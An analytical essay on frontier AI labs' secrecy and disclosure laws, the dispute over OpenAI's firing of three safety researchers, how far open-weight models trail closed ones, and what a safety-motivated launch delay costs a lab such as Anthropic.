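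California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, release a report with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to a state office. Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

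This lets the company decide first what the public may see. Anthropic removed an entire appendix and a few other passages from its risk report, citing public safety. That reason may well be valid for details of how it guards its weights. Readers can tell that material is missing, but they have to trust the company's reason for removing it.

A second California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train generative AI, with no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the state was taking its property without compensation and compelling it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had described the secrets it claimed too generally to show that a summary would expose any. The ruling leaves open whether a more detailed claim could succeed.

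Secrecy also affects what a lab's staff can tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

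The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared, which OpenAI considers sensitive.

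Whistleblower protections would not clearly cover such a case. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers internally or to the authorities. Neither gives employees a general right to share confidential information with a private evaluator, so an organisation like METR largely depends on what the lab agrees to show it.

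There is a serious argument for keeping some of this secret, because a published training method helps everyone who wants to build a powerful model, including people who will add no safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. On this view, OpenAI can be sincere about both reasons the GPT-4 report gives for withholding details, competition and safety.

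The argument justifies withholding weights, detailed training recipes and instructions for getting around safeguards. It is a much weaker reason for withholding the results of safety tests, the number of serious incidents or the fact that a lab is using an unreleased model internally. If a safety finding would help an attacker, the lab could show it in confidence to a regulator or an independent evaluator. The public would then have to rely on the regulator's or evaluator's judgement, but no longer on the lab's alone.

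## Lead time: how long an AI lab stays ahead, and what a delay costs

A lab that cannot patent its methods or keep them secret for long still has a lead for the months it takes its rivals to catch up. How much slowing down costs the lab depends largely on how long that lead lasts and what the lab can earn during it.

### How long copying took in manufacturing

In the Yale survey, Levin and colleagues asked how long a rival would need to copy an innovation well enough "to have a significant impact on the market". The table sorts 129 lines of business by their managers' median answer:

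| Time to copy (Yale, 1983) | Major new product, no patent | Typical new product, no patent |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 3 | 18 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 22 | 67 |
| 1 to 3 years | 89 | 39 |
| 3 to 5 years | 12 | 4 |
| More than 5 years | 1 | 1 |
| Not possible in time to matter | 2 | 0 |

By far the most common estimate was that rivals would need one to three years to copy a major product. They could copy ordinary improvements faster, within a year in 85 of the 129 lines of business.

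Copying was also expensive. The most common estimate of the cost of copying a major unpatented product was 51% to 75% of what the innovator had spent on research and development. If a pump cost $50 million to develop, a rival would spend at least $25 million to copy it. Costs were especially high for some complicated products, such as guided missiles, even where patents gave little protection. Levin and colleagues presume that such products are expensive to take apart and understand. A frontier model is complicated too, but distillation lets a rival skip much of that work.

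*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took roughly a tenth of the computation used to train OpenAI's o1, though the o1 figure is speculative. This comparison probably understates how much computation imitation takes, because labs use most of their computing power for experiments. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

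### How far rivals trail in AI

Nobody appears to have asked AI labs the Yale question, but several groups estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which customers can use only through their owners. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the public release of each major open-weight model's weights and the earlier day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models.

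Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day from January to late May 2026, using its own index. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. The average lag was four months on this test and six months on a stricter one, which required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed model.

Two other estimates cover only the ability to find and exploit security flaws. One is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The other is from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tested GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai).

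| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, at release | 130 days |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, at release | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber abilities, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

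Most of these lags would have been unusually short for a major product in 1983. But the managers in the Yale survey estimated how long a rival needed to affect the market, while these figures measure how long a rival took to match a test score, which may happen well before it wins any customers. It's also unclear that each new model counts as a major innovation, since labs release several a year and many are closer to the "typical" product in the Yale table.

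The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. Epoch AI suggests that the makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests. However, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests at the same time, so privacy may not explain the whole change. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one of the nine tests, a set of computing tasks, but scored 34% against the leader's 63% on a set of scientific tasks.

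Release dates also don't show when a lab finished a model. Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro at least eight days before Moonshot released its weights, so Raschka's 64 days slightly overstates how long Moonshot took to build a comparable model. Unreleased models probably matter more, because a closed lab may have a model for months before selling it, or may never sell it to the public. In either case, public scores understate the lab's lead.

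In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two measures of a lead: how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Most estimates measure the first because the second requires a forecast. By 3 December, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed since the model's release. Anthropic can't tell from that figure when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on that date, although the answer would matter more for its profits.

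Among the closed labs, the leads are much smaller. On the October index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. Anthropic was clearly ahead of the makers of open-weight models but barely ahead of OpenAI. Six models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

### What turns a lead into profit

Imitation lags in the Yale survey had little connection with managers' ratings of lead time. A lead can therefore still be valuable when the lag is short, and what a firm can do while it is ahead may matter more. Levin and colleagues grouped 130 industries by their answers about products. In the largest group, of 68 industries, patents scored 3.8, lead time 5.6, the learning curve 5.3, and sales and service 5.7. In another group of 20 industries, lead time scored 4.0 and the learning curve 4.2. The Carnegie Mellon survey answers also linked lead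 time to manufacturing and sales.

*Old Moats for New Models* (2024), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj, was an early attempt to apply Teece's theory to generative AI. They expected a few companies to dominate the market by controlling complementary assets, and newcomers to be limited to lesser roles. They thought the best hope for open models might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness against other large companies.

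Part of this has held up. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models on the October index, followed by Google. The two leaders were newcomers, though both relied on money and computing capacity from larger technology companies. Meta did break with the other large companies for a while by releasing its Llama models, but by April 2026 it seemed to be backing away from open weights, according to Epoch AI. The economists' argument about American incumbents does not explain well why the strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China.

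Computing capacity is the complementary asset that most clearly separates frontier labs from the rest. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. But OpenAI and Google also have vast computing capacity, so Anthropic's capacity protects it only from smaller rivals, not its closest ones. A lab also has to pay for its capacity whether or not it stays ahead. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

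Customers seem to be a weaker form of protection. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards, and Mowshowitz notes that its models had compared poorly with its rivals' for a while. Seasonal effects may account for some of the slowdown, but the timing is what one would expect if many customers can easily switch to whichever model is best.

They can also move to whichever is cheapest. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says many people still pay for the most capable model, but the cost of a task falls sharply once an open-weight model can do it. On this account, a lab earns most from work that only its newest model can do, and has to keep finding more of it.

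Usage data is the closest equivalent to the learning curve. A lab that runs its own model can see where users correct it or give up, and can train on that. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that such training could become the first technical area in which closed labs clearly dominate. Developers of open-weight models learn less from their users, many of whom run the models on their own machines. But a lab with a slightly worse model and more users might gain more from usage data than the leader does.

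The last asset is a lab's ability to use its best model to develop the next one, which has no real parallel in the surveys. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of the people working on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. That suggests AI was making them more productive, but the analysis covers one project and measures the code they produced, not whether models improved.

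### Whether leads grow or shrink

If AI research done by AI becomes important enough, a small lead could grow by itself. The leading lab would use the best AI research assistant to build a better one, attracting more customers and investors along the way. The gap between labs could widen even if their computing budgets kept the same proportions. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the benefit of having a better research assistant to be noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A lab can strengthen the effect by using a model internally before selling it, which also keeps rivals from distilling it in the meantime.

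The argument that a lab's lead erodes rests mostly on past examples. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Followers can also hire a lab's researchers or distil its models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold.

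So far, the measured lags show no strong trend. Epoch AI's average was three months for the period from 2023 to late 2025 and four months for early 2026, while AISI's estimate for cyber abilities fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The lags Raschka reports rise and fall from one model to the next. If leads had been compounding rapidly, the lags would probably have lengthened more.

If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in months stays the same. The public scores also exclude the models that labs keep for themselves, where compounding would probably show up first. The evidence therefore counts against large gains from compounding up to 2026, but it is a much weaker guide to the next few years.

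### What a delay costs: an illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab makes a profit of $2 billion a month while its new model is ahead, and $0.5 billion a month both before the launch and after rivals catch up. A six-month lead then earns the lab an extra $1.5 billion a month, or $9 billion in total.

Suppose the lab alone delays its launch by two months, and its rivals still catch up on the original date. It is then ahead for four months instead of six and earns an extra $6 billion instead of $9 billion, so the delay costs it $3 billion. If all the labs delay by two months, it keeps its six-month lead and its $9 billion, but receives the money two months later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that wait costs about $140 million.

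The same delay does more damage to a lab with a shorter lead:

| Lead over the nearest rival | Extra profit with no delay | Extra profit if the lab alone delays two months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $9 billion | $6 billion |
| 3 months | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 1 month | $1.5 billion | None, and the rival leads for a month |

The most doubtful assumption is that rivals catch up on the same date whatever the lab does. This is reasonable if they are making the same discoveries independently. But if they need to see the new model first, either to distil it or to learn from its success what to try, delaying the launch also delays them, and the lab keeps most of its lead even if no other lab delays. A lab that delays alone is therefore likely to lose more of its lead over another frontier lab than over an imitator.

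The example also assumes that profits fall as soon as a rival catches up. If customers are slow to switch, the lead is worth more than $9 billion, and a lab that launches second may find that customers have already chosen a rival. If each model helps build the next, a two-month delay could also shorten every later lead.

However, the example leaves out any benefits of the delay. A lab that uses the two months to prevent the theft of its model's weights may protect more profit than it gives up, because a thief would match that model immediately.

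### Delays that Anthropic has made and proposed

In October, Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month in training a new model. The company delayed the training to strengthen protection against the theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth.

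On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company would delay its next frontier model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety work. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was not good enough by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It is unclear whether this is the delay disclosed in October or a further one.

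At the rates in the illustration, a six-week delay would cost a lab about $2 billion if its rivals did not wait. The real cost to Anthropic could be much lower, since its current models stay on sale and its smaller research projects continue. It could also be higher, given how close OpenAI was in October.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, except to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The six-week delay shows that the company will accept at least a short delay without waiting for others. Mowshowitz had also written that the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, which fits better with the delay.

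Amodei's proposals for stricter laws include mandatory outside testing, evaluators with access like that of employees, and a power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In his essay, he also suggests that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

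AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), a news digest, reports that Anthropic's self-imposed wait between training a model and using it to develop the next is only 14 days. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 makes commercial sense. At the illustration's rates, a lab that waited alone would lose about $0.7 billion over 14 days and $3 billion to $4.5 billion over 60 to 90. If its rivals had to wait too, it would keep most of that money, so a company can sincerely want a longer wait and still be unwilling to adopt it alone.

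Critics have a reason to be suspicious, because an equal delay keeps the labs in their current order, which benefits whoever is in front. Testing requirements are also a heavier burden for a small company than for one with Anthropic's revenue. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry, or its largest firms, shapes regulation to suit itself.

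But a shared interest in a rule does not make the rule bad, and who gains would depend on the details. If the wait applies only to models above some high level of ability, the leader has to stop first, and followers can close part of the gap before they reach that level. A small company far below it would not have to wait. A requirement that every developer pay for the same expensive tests would be much easier to criticise as a barrier to competition.

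Apart from profit, another argument for a long lead is that a lab can use part of it for safety work and still be first. For example, a lab six months ahead could take two months for extra testing and still be four months ahead. A lab only one month ahead would lose its lead by doing the same, so on this view a close race is dangerous even if every lab in it would prefer to be careful.

To spend its lead on safety, a lab has to know how large that lead is, but it cannot see its rivals' unreleased models. It also has no obligation to spend the lead this way, and a lab that expects its lead to compound has a strong reason not to. Advance commitments, such as a fixed waiting period that outside evaluators can check, would help.

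The lead over countries outside the agreement also limits how long a law can make labs wait. A 90-day wait is nearly as long as the 93-day lead that the best American model had over Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. This comparison probably overstates the risk, because the gap was wider on private tests and in cyber abilities, and because Chinese labs that learn from American models would have to wait longer for the next ones. It would be more accurate for a Chinese lab that no longer needed to learn from American models.
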